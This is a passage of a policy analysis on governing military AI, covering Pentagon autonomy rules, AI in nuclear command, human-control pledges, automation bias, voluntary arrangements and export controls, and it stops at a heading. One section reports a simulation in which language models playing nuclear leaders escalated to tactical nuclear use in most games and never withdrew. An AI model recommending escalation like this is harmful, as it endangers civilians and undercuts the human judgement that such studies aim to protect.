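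- A system may not enter service until it has passed a test. To be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need some 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. For one failure in a million, they need three million.
- An operator can shut the system off. This takes a working radio link, or a timer that ends the mission without one.

### The Pentagon's directive

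Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, combines most of these limits. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must keep to the area and time its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or request instructions. It must also pass realistic tests against an adversary that adapts. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before they enter service.

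The directive prohibits no type of weapon, though, and the word "appropriate" is open to interpretation. A commander may exercise judgement by choosing when and where to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack don't need the review, an exemption that would probably cover a Patriot battery guarding a base. The exemption is reasonable because nobody can approve every shot at a salvo of missiles, but a system of this sort shot down the Tornado in 2003.

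In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive to account for AI's growing abilities, according to WTOP News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). In July, Tan (2026) was still arguing in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* over how the Pentagon should revise its terms. The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the revision foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor it, whereas at present a person initiates them. The revision also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas, and a Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The chapter on the future of targeting suggests that the Pentagon regards its present limits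 as temporary, though it does not order the military to field anything.

The Pentagon has also resisted limits from its suppliers. WTOP News reports that when Anthropic asked for contractual assurances that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be able to use them for any purpose it considered lawful.

### From sensor to launch

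Governments have made their firmest pledges about nuclear command and control, where a failure could do the most harm. AI could be used at every step of the process: sensing, assessment, advice, the order and its execution.

Sensing begins with satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars pick up the missiles later. Machine learning could help to tell a rocket plume from a forest fire, or to find submarines and mobile launchers. But no nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so the software would have to learn from test launches and simulations, and it could misread something that neither included. An adversary could also corrupt the training data or the live feed (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025).

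Officers compare data from different sensors with each other and with intelligence to judge whether an attack is under way and how large it is. Software can merge these sources much faster than people can. But if the same model interprets both satellite and radar data, one flaw in the model can produce two reports that seem to confirm each other.

Advice to the leader sets out options and their likely consequences. A language model could draft this advice in seconds, but it might leave out the option of waiting or present a guess as a firm estimate. A leader with a few minutes to read would have trouble noticing either.

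The order then has to reach the forces, perhaps through damaged networks, and they have to know it is genuine. AI could route the message around broken links and detect forgeries. The worst failure would be sending an order that nobody decided to give. Software could also accept a forged order or reject a genuine cancellation as a forgery.

Missile crews, submarines and bombers carry out nuclear strikes, and uncrewed carriers such as Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, may also do so. Ballistic missiles can't turn back as bombers can, so a shut-off mechanism for them is useful only before launch.

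AI could make some of these steps safer. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) describes many of the benefits and risks as closely connected. For example, software that analyses a warning two minutes sooner gives officers two more minutes to check it, but only if their superiors don't set the deadline two minutes earlier.

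### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and rated the report as highly reliable. It then reported four more missiles.

A missile from the American Midwest takes about 30 minutes to reach the Soviet Union. Ground radars could not see over the horizon, so they could check a satellite warning only in roughly the last 15 minutes. Waiting for the radars therefore left the Soviet leadership at most 15 minutes to decide, give the order and launch its missiles.

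Petrov told the Washington Post in 1999 that he took about five minutes to report a false alarm. He found it odd that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted a system that had been rushed into service. He thought he had about an even chance of being right. No missiles arrived, and investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket plumes.

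Much of this account rests on Petrov's own memory. Russian officials have also said that the Soviet command would not have launched on one source of warning, so a different report from him may well not have led to war. Even so, when the sensing step failed, Petrov assessed the warning correctly because he knew things that were not on his screen, including how an attack would probably look and how immature the system was.

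A modern classifier trained on years of cloud reflections might not have raised the alarm. But a system that had merged all the evidence into a single confident verdict would have given Petrov less reason to doubt the alarm. Petrov was also not deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. If he had reported the alarm as genuine and Soviet leaders had launched, a human would still have made the decision to launch.

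### What governments have promised

The pledges of human control differ on exactly this point, which is easy to miss because they sound so similar.

| Statement | Who made it | What people are to control | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, July 2022 | United States, United Kingdom, France | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Joint written text |
| Lima meeting, November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | The decision to use nuclear weapons | White House statement, echoed in a Chinese summary |
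| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Written resolution, not legally binding |
| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping | Major military operations, in the American account; AI in general, in the Chinese one | No published joint text |

The three Western powers submitted their paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The word "informing" in the paper extends the promise to the warning and assessment steps, so it would cover an officer in Petrov's position. The United States and Britain also made the promise separately in 2022, the United States in its Nuclear Posture Review and Britain in a defence AI policy that promised human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times.

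Su and colleagues recount that the United States put the wording into the first draft of its political declaration on military AI in February 2023, then removed it by November because consultations with allies suggested that the subject needed much more discussion. The wording returned in 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding text from a summit in Seoul. More than 60 countries endorsed the blueprint, including Pakistan and the three Western nuclear powers. China attended the summit but did not endorse the blueprint.

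The Biden-Xi statement was therefore an advance, since it publicly committed China's leader to the principle. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* called it a first-of-its-kind step between the two countries on nuclear arms and AI. But the statement covers less than the Western text, because a state could hand all warning and assessment to software and still keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

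National promises can lapse without much notice. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued guidance under its National Security Memorandum-25 that barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded and replaced Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance. Unless a newer order repeats the ban, it has presumably lapsed. Congress had already put a related principle into the defence act of December 2024, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. A president can't repeal that provision alone, but a statement of policy is a weak form of law.

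The General Assembly adopted its resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, states keep "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. RSIS (2026) notes that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the text or abstained.

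The three governments behind the 2022 paper voted against the resolution demanding human control, most likely because it ties that demand to the elimination of nuclear weapons and lets states without them set terms for those that have them. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, also names the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as one of the resolution's limits. The vote is poor evidence that any of the opponents wants machines to launch missiles.

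Later statements have divided the same way. India told a General Assembly committee in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to The Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable*. At a conference in early December, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

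### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The claim that they reached an understanding on military AI comes mainly from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports more than one version of it from him. He first said that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". He then said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

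Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries the Chinese account from the state news agency Xinhua. In it, Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The sentence on AI doesn't mention armed forces or nuclear weapons, and it presents the idea as Xi's proposal. Xi had used nearly the same words at the White House in September, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*, so the statement doesn't independently confirm that anything new happened in Shenzhen.

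Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. No written statement released after the talks included the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

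Bessent's version is broader than the Lima statement because it also covers conventional war, but it is much vaguer. "Major" could exclude a single drone strike or the jamming of a satellite, either of which might start a crisis. "Involved" is a weaker requirement than "control", since an officer who switches on a system and then leaves it unsupervised has been involved. A commander could not turn any of this into an order, and a Chinese officer who ignored it would not have broken any commitment that Beijing has published.

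On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that is at least in writing. In it, they repeat that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks without giving a date. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions.

### What a person in the loop guarantees

A rule that a person must approve an action helps only if the person sometimes refuses when the machine is wrong. Experiments on automation bias test whether people do. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always accurate but that the aid was not always accurate.

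Students who relied on the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students who had only the gauges missed 3 per cent of them. When the aid told students to do something that the gauges contradicted, the students with the aid did it about 65 per cent of the time. An officer who behaved like this would stop only about a third of a system's wrong recommendations, and a second officer reading the same screen might not stop many more.

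A missile officer would surely take more care than students in a laboratory, who had little to lose, but the students had the correct answer in front of them and an officer facing a satellite warning would not. Training may help. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Over-reliance on the AI was worst among people who knew a little about the technology and levelled off among those who knew most. Su and colleagues warn that operators may also trust a system too little, and an officer who has seen ten false alarms may dismiss a real warning.

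The quality of the advice matters as well. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, tested it in a simulation where three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn a model assessed its opponent, sent a public signal and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total. No model chose to give way or withdraw, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and far more aggressive in games with a known deadline.

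These results do not show how a model would act inside a real command system. The states were fictional, nobody could die, and the models may have treated the exercise as a game to win. Payne did not test human players in the same games, so the 95 per cent figure has no human baseline. Developers have since released newer models. The effect of the deadline is the most useful finding, because a leader facing incoming missiles would have a deadline, and a tester who examined GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have judged it cautious.

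Together, the two kinds of study describe software that recommends escalation and hurried people who tend to accept what it recommends. Petrov had some protection against this because he knew the system's weaknesses, had time to think, and could report a false alarm on his own authority. To secure the same protection, states would also have to pledge that operators will have information that does not pass through the AI, a minimum time for review, and authority to refuse.

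### Leaving the other side's nuclear command alone

The limits discussed so far concern a state's own nuclear command. Kahl's list for Washington and Beijing includes a pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command. Neither government gains from accidentally making the other fear a first strike. If interference makes warning screens go blank during a crisis, the officers watching them may conclude that a strike has begun and that they have only minutes to use their missiles before losing them.

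It makes little sense to forbid interference with nuclear command only when AI does it. A screen that goes blank because of a human hacker is just as frightening, and the victim could not tell the difference. A promise not to disrupt nuclear command by any means would be clearer. It should still mention AI, because a cyber agent that spreads by itself might enter a nuclear network that its operators never meant to touch. Each side would have to program its agents to stay out of such networks and to stop when they cannot determine which network they are in.

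Sun observed that some satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A military that expects to fight a conventional war will want to attack the links that guide conventional missiles, so it may refuse a pledge that puts them off limits. If the two governments listed the protected systems, they would reveal which ones matter most. Spying is another difficulty, since each side wants to watch the other's nuclear forces for signs of attack, and a program planted in a network for spying can look much like one planted for sabotage.

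For these reasons the pledge would be most believable in peacetime and early in a crisis, and much less so once fighting had begun. It would still be useful, and more so with a procedure for reporting suspected attacks to the other side. There is a precedent in the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately if they detected signs of interference with their missile warning systems. A similar procedure between the United States and China would let the accused side deny the attack, or admit an error, before anyone acted on the suspicion.

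### Beyond the human in the loop

Su and colleagues argue that keeping a "human in the loop" is too narrow a basis for governing AI in nuclear forces. The phrase doesn't specify how much control is enough, and nuclear-armed states differ in who may authorise a launch and how. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI in conventional forces could raise the nuclear risk without being involved in that decision, for example by guiding precise long-range missiles and tracking the mobile launchers on which a rival's deterrent depends. A government that expected to lose its launchers might use them early, even with people in charge at every step.

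One proposal combines a general principle with more specific limits that states can revise as the technology changes. All nuclear-armed states would commit to human control over nuclear decisions. They would then identify the systems where advanced AI worries them most and agree on technical red lines for each. National rules would cover conventional systems that affect nuclear forces, such as missile defences and surveillance under water and in space.

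Su and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles. States that feel they are behind may accept the risks of AI in order to catch up, and Russia was reportedly reluctant to discuss even the general commitment. Outsiders would struggle to check whether states were respecting the red lines. Choosing a forum is also difficult. The NPT leaves out India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, and its members again failed to reach consensus at the review conference that ended in May 2026, as Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes.

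The existing pledges do leave a gap, but some of the proposed limits should be easier to obtain than others because they protect the state that adopts them. A state could require two sensors to agree, each interpreted by different software, before any warning reaches its leader. It could also keep AI out of the transmission of launch orders and require every list of options to include waiting. A government has good reason to do all this even if its rivals do nothing, because its own population may be the first victim of a false alarm in its system. These limits would slow its response somewhat. The delay matters most to a state that fears losing its missiles in a first strike, and least to one with submarines that would survive it.

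Limits on tracking a rival's launchers and submarines are harder to adopt without a treaty because they mostly protect the rival. A state that adopts them gives up a military advantage in return for a calmer opponent. Few governments will do that alone, and an unwritten understanding like the one from Shenzhen would give them little reason to think the other side was doing the same.

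## What can voluntary arrangements among states achieve?

Unlike the understanding from Shenzhen, a voluntary arrangement has a written text and members who keep meeting. It creates no legal duty, but it may still change what its members' armed forces do, mostly through manuals, contracts and training courses.

### How a promise without legal force works

Shared definitions let states compare their promises. Two allies may both promise to test targeting software rigorously, while one runs it in a simulator and the other tests it on a firing range. If they agree on what a test record must contain, an officer from one army can form some opinion of the other's system without seeing its code.

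Peer review puts pressure on states to follow voluntary standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets non-binding standards against money laundering, sends experts from some members to examine the laws of others and publishes what they find. Banks are wary of countries on its "grey list", and governments have rewritten laws to get off it. The main declarations on military AI have no comparable review process, and defence ministries would let foreign examiners see much less than finance ministries do.

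Training works more slowly. An officer who has studied automation bias stays in service after the government that endorsed the text has lost office.

States can probably influence each other most by placing conditions on military cooperation, because a state that does not meet them could lose that cooperation. In 2003, British crews flew through airspace that American Patriot batteries were guarding. An ally in that position could ask how the batteries classify aircraft and keep its own aircraft away until it gets an answer. Rivals cannot put this kind of pressure on each other.

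Voluntary rules can also become law. Informal groups of supplier states draw up lists of sensitive goods, and the European Union copies these lists into its export regulation. A company in any of the 27 member states then breaks the law if it ships a listed item out of the EU without a licence, even though no government signed a treaty on the list.

### The American declaration

The United States published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and relaunched it that November with revised wording. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including most NATO members, Japan and South Korea, but not China, Russia or India.

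The declaration contains ten measures. Endorsers agree to review military AI for compliance with international law and to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, including weapons. They also agree to take steps against unintended bias and to keep records that their own defence staff can audit. Each system should have a defined purpose and be tested for that purpose throughout its service life. Operators should learn a system's limits well enough to resist automation bias, and armed forces should be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.

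These are sensible rules against accidents and harm to civilians. An army that followed them would have told its Patriot crews what its testers had found. But endorsing states don't have to show their records to anyone outside their own defence ministries, and much of the text depends on words such as "appropriate".

The endorsers first met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up three working groups. The United States and Bahrain led one on assurance, which means testing a system and showing that it works as intended. Canada and Portugal led one on accountability, and Austria led one on oversight. A small defence ministry that has never bought an AI system could learn a good deal from such a group, probably more than from the declaration.

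The declaration's standing under the Trump administration is hard to establish, because such an arrangement has no exit procedure and a government can abandon it by sending nobody to the next meeting. In June 2025 the United States still joined a regional consultation on military AI that European governments attended, according to Afina (2026), in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). That September the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A political declaration doesn't centralise control, so the administration could keep endorsing it without contradicting that position. It is less clear whether the administration will commit money and staff to a project begun under Biden, and without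 American staff the working groups would need a new leader.

### Three summits

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Companies and academics attend alongside governments, and each summit has ended with a voluntary document.

| Summit | What the endorsers accept | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
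| The Hague, February 2023 | *Call to Action*: people stay responsible for decisions, and states should draw up national frameworks | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | *Blueprint for Action*: compliance with law, safeguards against malfunction, human control in nuclear decisions | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | *Pathways to Action*: 20 principles on responsibility, chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training | 35 at the summit, 45 on a later list | No | No |

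In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 governments present signed the declaration, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. That is about 40 per cent, compared with roughly two-thirds in Seoul. More have signed since, with RSIS (2026) counting 40 by late February and an undated list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), showing 45.

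The document also commits its signatories to little. They are to share information on national oversight "where consistent with national security", so a state that shares nothing can still claim to comply. The opening paragraph mentions the benefits of military AI, including better protection of civilians and less danger to soldiers, before its risks (REAIM, 2026). None of the principles that Dawn describes seems demanding enough to explain why 50 governments did not sign.

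Relations with Washington are probably part of the explanation. Delegates at the summit told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements (Waldersee, 2026). The Spanish list partly fits this. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all depend heavily on American protection against Russia, are missing from it. But Romania and Finland are in a similar position and signed, so dependence can't be the only reason.

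China endorsed the first document but not the other two. The Seoul document's nuclear clause may have deterred China, since it went further than what Xi accepted in Lima two months later. RSIS doubts there will be a fourth summit and thinks any further summit would have to do more than produce documents.

### The United Nations track

At the United Nations, the same two sponsors have won far more support. In 2024, South Korea and the Netherlands put forward resolution 79/239, the first General Assembly resolution on military AI in general. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* lists North Korea and Russia as the two opponents. The resolution encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks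 of military AI, including miscalculation and the spread of weapons to armed groups, and asked the Secretary-General to collect views.

The UN Secretary-General's report on military AI came out in June 2025. Bruun and colleagues describe it as the first by a Secretary-General on the subject. It compiles submissions from governments, the Red Cross, campaign groups and others, and recommends that states begin a dedicated process that all of them could join. In December the General Assembly took a smaller step. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Assembly decided in resolution 80/58 to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, after which officials would send the First Committee a factual summary.

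That resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, which had supported the 2024 text, voted against this one, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) recorded the US reversal at the committee stage. The United Nations did not list China among the opponents or abstainers. So although China had declined to endorse the Seoul document, it raised no objection to talks on the same subject at the UN, where it has helped shape the rules from the start.

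The exchanges took place on 15–17 June 2026, without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that experts described systems already in use, such as the Maven Smart System, with which US forces identified targets in Iran. Participants worried most about the pace of decisions and its effect on human judgement. They discussed several options, including a legal ban on AI in targeting, exchanges of information, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. They agreed on none of these, and Russia rejected anything binding, but most participants wanted to continue the discussions.

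The Assembly kept the subject on its agenda in the autumn. In early November, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), on the South Korean government site Korea.net, announced that the UN had adopted the Korean-Dutch resolution again. This was presumably the First Committee's vote, since the full Assembly usually votes in December. The announcement lists "structured dialogue" among its key terms, which suggests something more regular than three days of informal talks. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from GCSP, a Geneva training centre for diplomats and officers, suggests that the exchanges could grow into a single forum for a subject now discussed in several, but expects the great powers' reluctance to make that difficult.

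UNIDIR has set up a centre on AI, peace and security. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the centre receives money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, and is drafting voluntary guidelines for the companies that build military AI. The United States is helping to pay for research at the UN while voting against talks there. It may see less risk in research, which can't turn into a negotiation without its consent.

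### Signed by those who need it least?

Critics complain that all these texts are worded so loosely that a state can sign without changing anything, and that the states whose weapons cause the most concern don't sign.

The complaint about wording is largely right, because no state can be shown to have broken a rule that testing must be "appropriate". The complaint about membership needs some qualification. The A Coruña list lacks the United States, China, Russia, Israel, India and Iran, and about two-thirds of it is European. However, it includes Ukraine, which daily uses drones that steer themselves through the last part of an attack, as well as Turkey, a large exporter of armed drones, and three nuclear-armed states (Britain, France and Pakistan). These countries have many military capabilities that they could restrain. Still, it is doubtful that a country fighting for its survival would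 give up a useful weapon because of a text like this, and Ukraine almost certainly wouldn't.

Supporters answer that the meetings matter more than the documents, because they teach officials how to ask for a test record, conduct a legal review or write a contract. The best evidence for this comes from the five regional consultations that UNIDIR ran in 2025, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. Some states reported that they had written or revised national AI strategies or rules for their armed forces since the 2024 round, and others described good practice in procurement and legal review. Afina takes this as a sign that regular dialogue helps states make progress.

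The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Governments were reporting on their own progress to an audience that wanted good news. Most of them would probably have written some AI strategy between 2024 and 2025 even without a summit, because ministers were already paying attention to the technology. UNIDIR also has an interest in the answer, since South Korea and Spain, which have both hosted REAIM, paid for the study, and UNIDIR (2026) says that it has advised each of the summit's hosts. The reported progress may still be real, but a fairer test would compare countries that attended with similar ones that didn't, and look at what their armed forces now require of suppliers.

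The consultations are more persuasive about what states lack. Afina found large gaps in expertise, data and institutions, and participants said that these gaps affect which rules a country can choose. A ministry with no engineer who can read a test report can't apply a rule on testing, however precisely it is worded. A tabletop exercise at the consultations addressed these gaps more directly than a summit speech could. In a fictional scenario, participants worked through buying and using AI systems, including jamming equipment, a swarm of reconnaissance drones and a decision-support system. They had to say what assurances they would demand, and officials who have practised this will ask suppliers better questions. They also rehearsed what to do when something went wrong.

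Many participants preferred the UN to REAIM as the place for talks between states, even though the REAIM summits are faster and admit companies. The two could divide the work. The UN can keep Russia and China in the talks, and a smaller group can write procurement guides and run exercises.

It would take little effort for endorsers to publish each year which office reviews their military AI, how many systems it has examined and how many it sent back, and doing so would answer much of the criticism about vagueness. Publishing these numbers would reveal very little about any weapon. A country that reported sending back no systems for five years would face questions, though a ministry could also make its reviews look rigorous by sending back trivial cases.

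### How suppliers agree on what not to sell

Declarations cover how a state uses its own systems, while supplier arrangements cover who else gets them. Supplier arrangements are closer to ordinary law because customs officers enforce them.

The Wassenaar Arrangement dates from 1996 and has 42 members, including the United States, Russia, Ukraine and India but not China. Its members maintain a list of munitions and a list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each member writes the lists into its own law and decides for itself whether to license a particular sale. Members tell each other about certain refusals. A member may still approve a sale that another refused within the past three years, but this can be embarrassing because it is supposed to report the approval to the others, normally within 60 days.

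The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement that the G7 countries founded in 1987, has 35 members and covers drones as well as missiles. Members apply a strong presumption against exporting any system that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, but have more discretion over systems with the same range and a smaller payload. The first Trump administration failed to persuade the other members to change the guidelines, so in 2020 it reinterpreted them on its own, announcing that it would apply the more lenient rule to large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour.

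Both groups decide by consensus, so any member can block a change to the lists. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Wassenaar members have found it hard to add new technologies. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment outside the arrangement, and favoured countries that adopted matching controls. A similar coalition could control military AI without Russia's agreement, but it would lose the larger group's one advantage, that Russian exporters are at least nominally under the same rules.

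These regimes have had successes. In the 1980s Argentina, Egypt and Iraq worked on a ballistic missile called Condor II with the help of European firms. Pressure from the suppliers' governments helped end the project, and Argentina later joined the missile regime. A ballistic missile needs large rocket motors and precise guidance, which few companies could then make, so governments had only a few suppliers to restrict.

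### Drones from shop parts

Export controls give states no good point at which to stop someone from building a small attack drone. The builder needs motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a flight controller, all of which hobbyists also buy, plus a cheap computer if the drone is to steer itself. The Wassenaar dual-use list covers drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for at least half an hour if they can also handle strong gusts. Many of the small drones that explode on impact in Ukraine fly for 20 minutes or less. The munitions list covers the finished weapon but not its off-the-shelf parts.

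The software is even harder to control. Wassenaar's rules exempt software that is freely available to the public, and an engineer can take an open-source program that recognises cars in traffic, retrain it on pictures of military trucks and send copies anywhere. Members could add a particular trained model to the munitions list to stop companies from selling it openly, but a single leak would be enough to defeat the control because the leaked copy couldn't be recovered.

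Thermal cameras illustrate both how export controls can work and where they fail. Wassenaar's rules exempt many cameras that take no more than nine frames a second, so manufacturers sell slowed-down versions. At that rate, a drone flying at 30 metres a second travels more than three metres between frames, which makes a moving vehicle hard to hit at night. But Chinese firms also make faster cameras, and China belongs to neither arrangement.

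Even strict national controls let some common parts through. CNN reported in January 2023 that Ukrainian intelligence officers had removed 52 components from an Iranian Shahed-136 attack drone and traced 40 of them to American companies, although Iran had been under heavy US sanctions for years. Controls still raise costs. Suppose they raise the price of a suitable computer from $100 to $300. A group that wants 200 drones would then pay an extra $40,000, which could stop a criminal gang but would hardly trouble a state-backed militia.

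China could do more about small drones than all the members of the missile regime together, because it makes most of the world's commercial ones. It has required export licences for some drones and parts since 2023, but it objects to the supplier groups as such. In December 2026 the General Assembly again adopted a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in peaceful uses of technology, and China's foreign ministry said that building technological barriers ran against what people want, according to CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026). Many developing countries share the complaint, because controls on dual-use goods also keep useful equipment from farmers and factories. To bring China into an arrangement, the other members would probably have to promise easier civilian trade in return for shared rules on military buyers.

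### Keeping weapons from armed groups

Participants in all of UNIDIR's consultations raised the spread of AI to armed groups. Robin Geiss, who heads the institute, told reporters in October 2026 that such groups already use AI for planning, operations and logistics. This doesn't mean that they have autonomous weapons, because planning an attack with a chatbot takes much less skill than building a drone that picks its own target. ABC News reports that UNIDIR is starting a project on armed groups' use of AI.

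Armed groups get drones in ways that export licences barely affect. In the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State dropped grenades from quadcopters that anyone could buy. The Houthis in Yemen got designs and parts from Iran, which belongs to neither supplier arrangement. Fighters can also capture weapons or buy them from soldiers.

Wassenaar members agreed on rules for shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles after these had become a danger to airliners, and the rules are a useful precedent for preventing theft and resale. Members agreed to export the missiles only to governments or their authorised agents, and to check before a sale whether the buyer could guard them. Their guidelines also call for storing the missiles apart from the launch mechanisms. Members could extend most of this to factory-built autonomous munitions. They could also add a software lock that stops the weapon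 from working without a code that its owner renews every few weeks, so that a stolen weapon would soon be useless to a thief who couldn't break the lock.

Such rules would cover the most capable weapons, which an armed group can't easily build for itself, but not improvised ones. To control those, governments depend more on the companies that sell parts. A shop that gets an order for 500 identical flight controllers from a new customer near a war zone can ask who the customer is before shipping. In 2003, Wassenaar members agreed to require a licence even for unlisted goods when the exporter learns they are meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo. They could extend that rule to armed groups anywhere, though it would work only when the seller knows, or takes the trouble to find out, who is buying.

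## What would a treaty on military AI contain, and can it be agreed?

A supplier arrangement affects who can buy a weapon, but its members can still build and use that weapon themselves. A treaty could place legally binding limits on what its parties do with the weapon. The proposal governments have discussed in most detail concerns autonomous weapons and would leave out most other military AI, including decision-support systems.

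### Two kinds of rule

Most states that want this treaty favour a two-part design. One part would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and, in many versions, all autonomous weapons that target people. The other would let armed forces use the remaining autonomous weapons under conditions, such as limits on the type of target and on the duration and area of the search, and requirements for human control.

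In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross proposes banning any autonomous weapon whose effects its users cannot anticipate and limit. It argues that a commander has to judge before an attack whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, and can't do so without knowing what the weapon will hit.

The Red Cross would also ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents a person. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and software may fail to tell them from soldiers who are still fighting. The Red Cross also warns that these weapons could spread to armed groups and that police forces could end up using them.

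It would allow autonomous attacks on objects only if they are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, radars and missiles. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be full of civilians again by the time a weapon finds it. A tank is much less likely to stop being a lawful target in that time.

Limits on duration and area also reduce what can change between the commander's decision and the strike. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour can reach any point within 10 kilometres in six minutes, an area of about 310 square kilometres. In an hour it can reach any point within 100 kilometres, an area a hundred times as large, and no commander could know who is in most of it.

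### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

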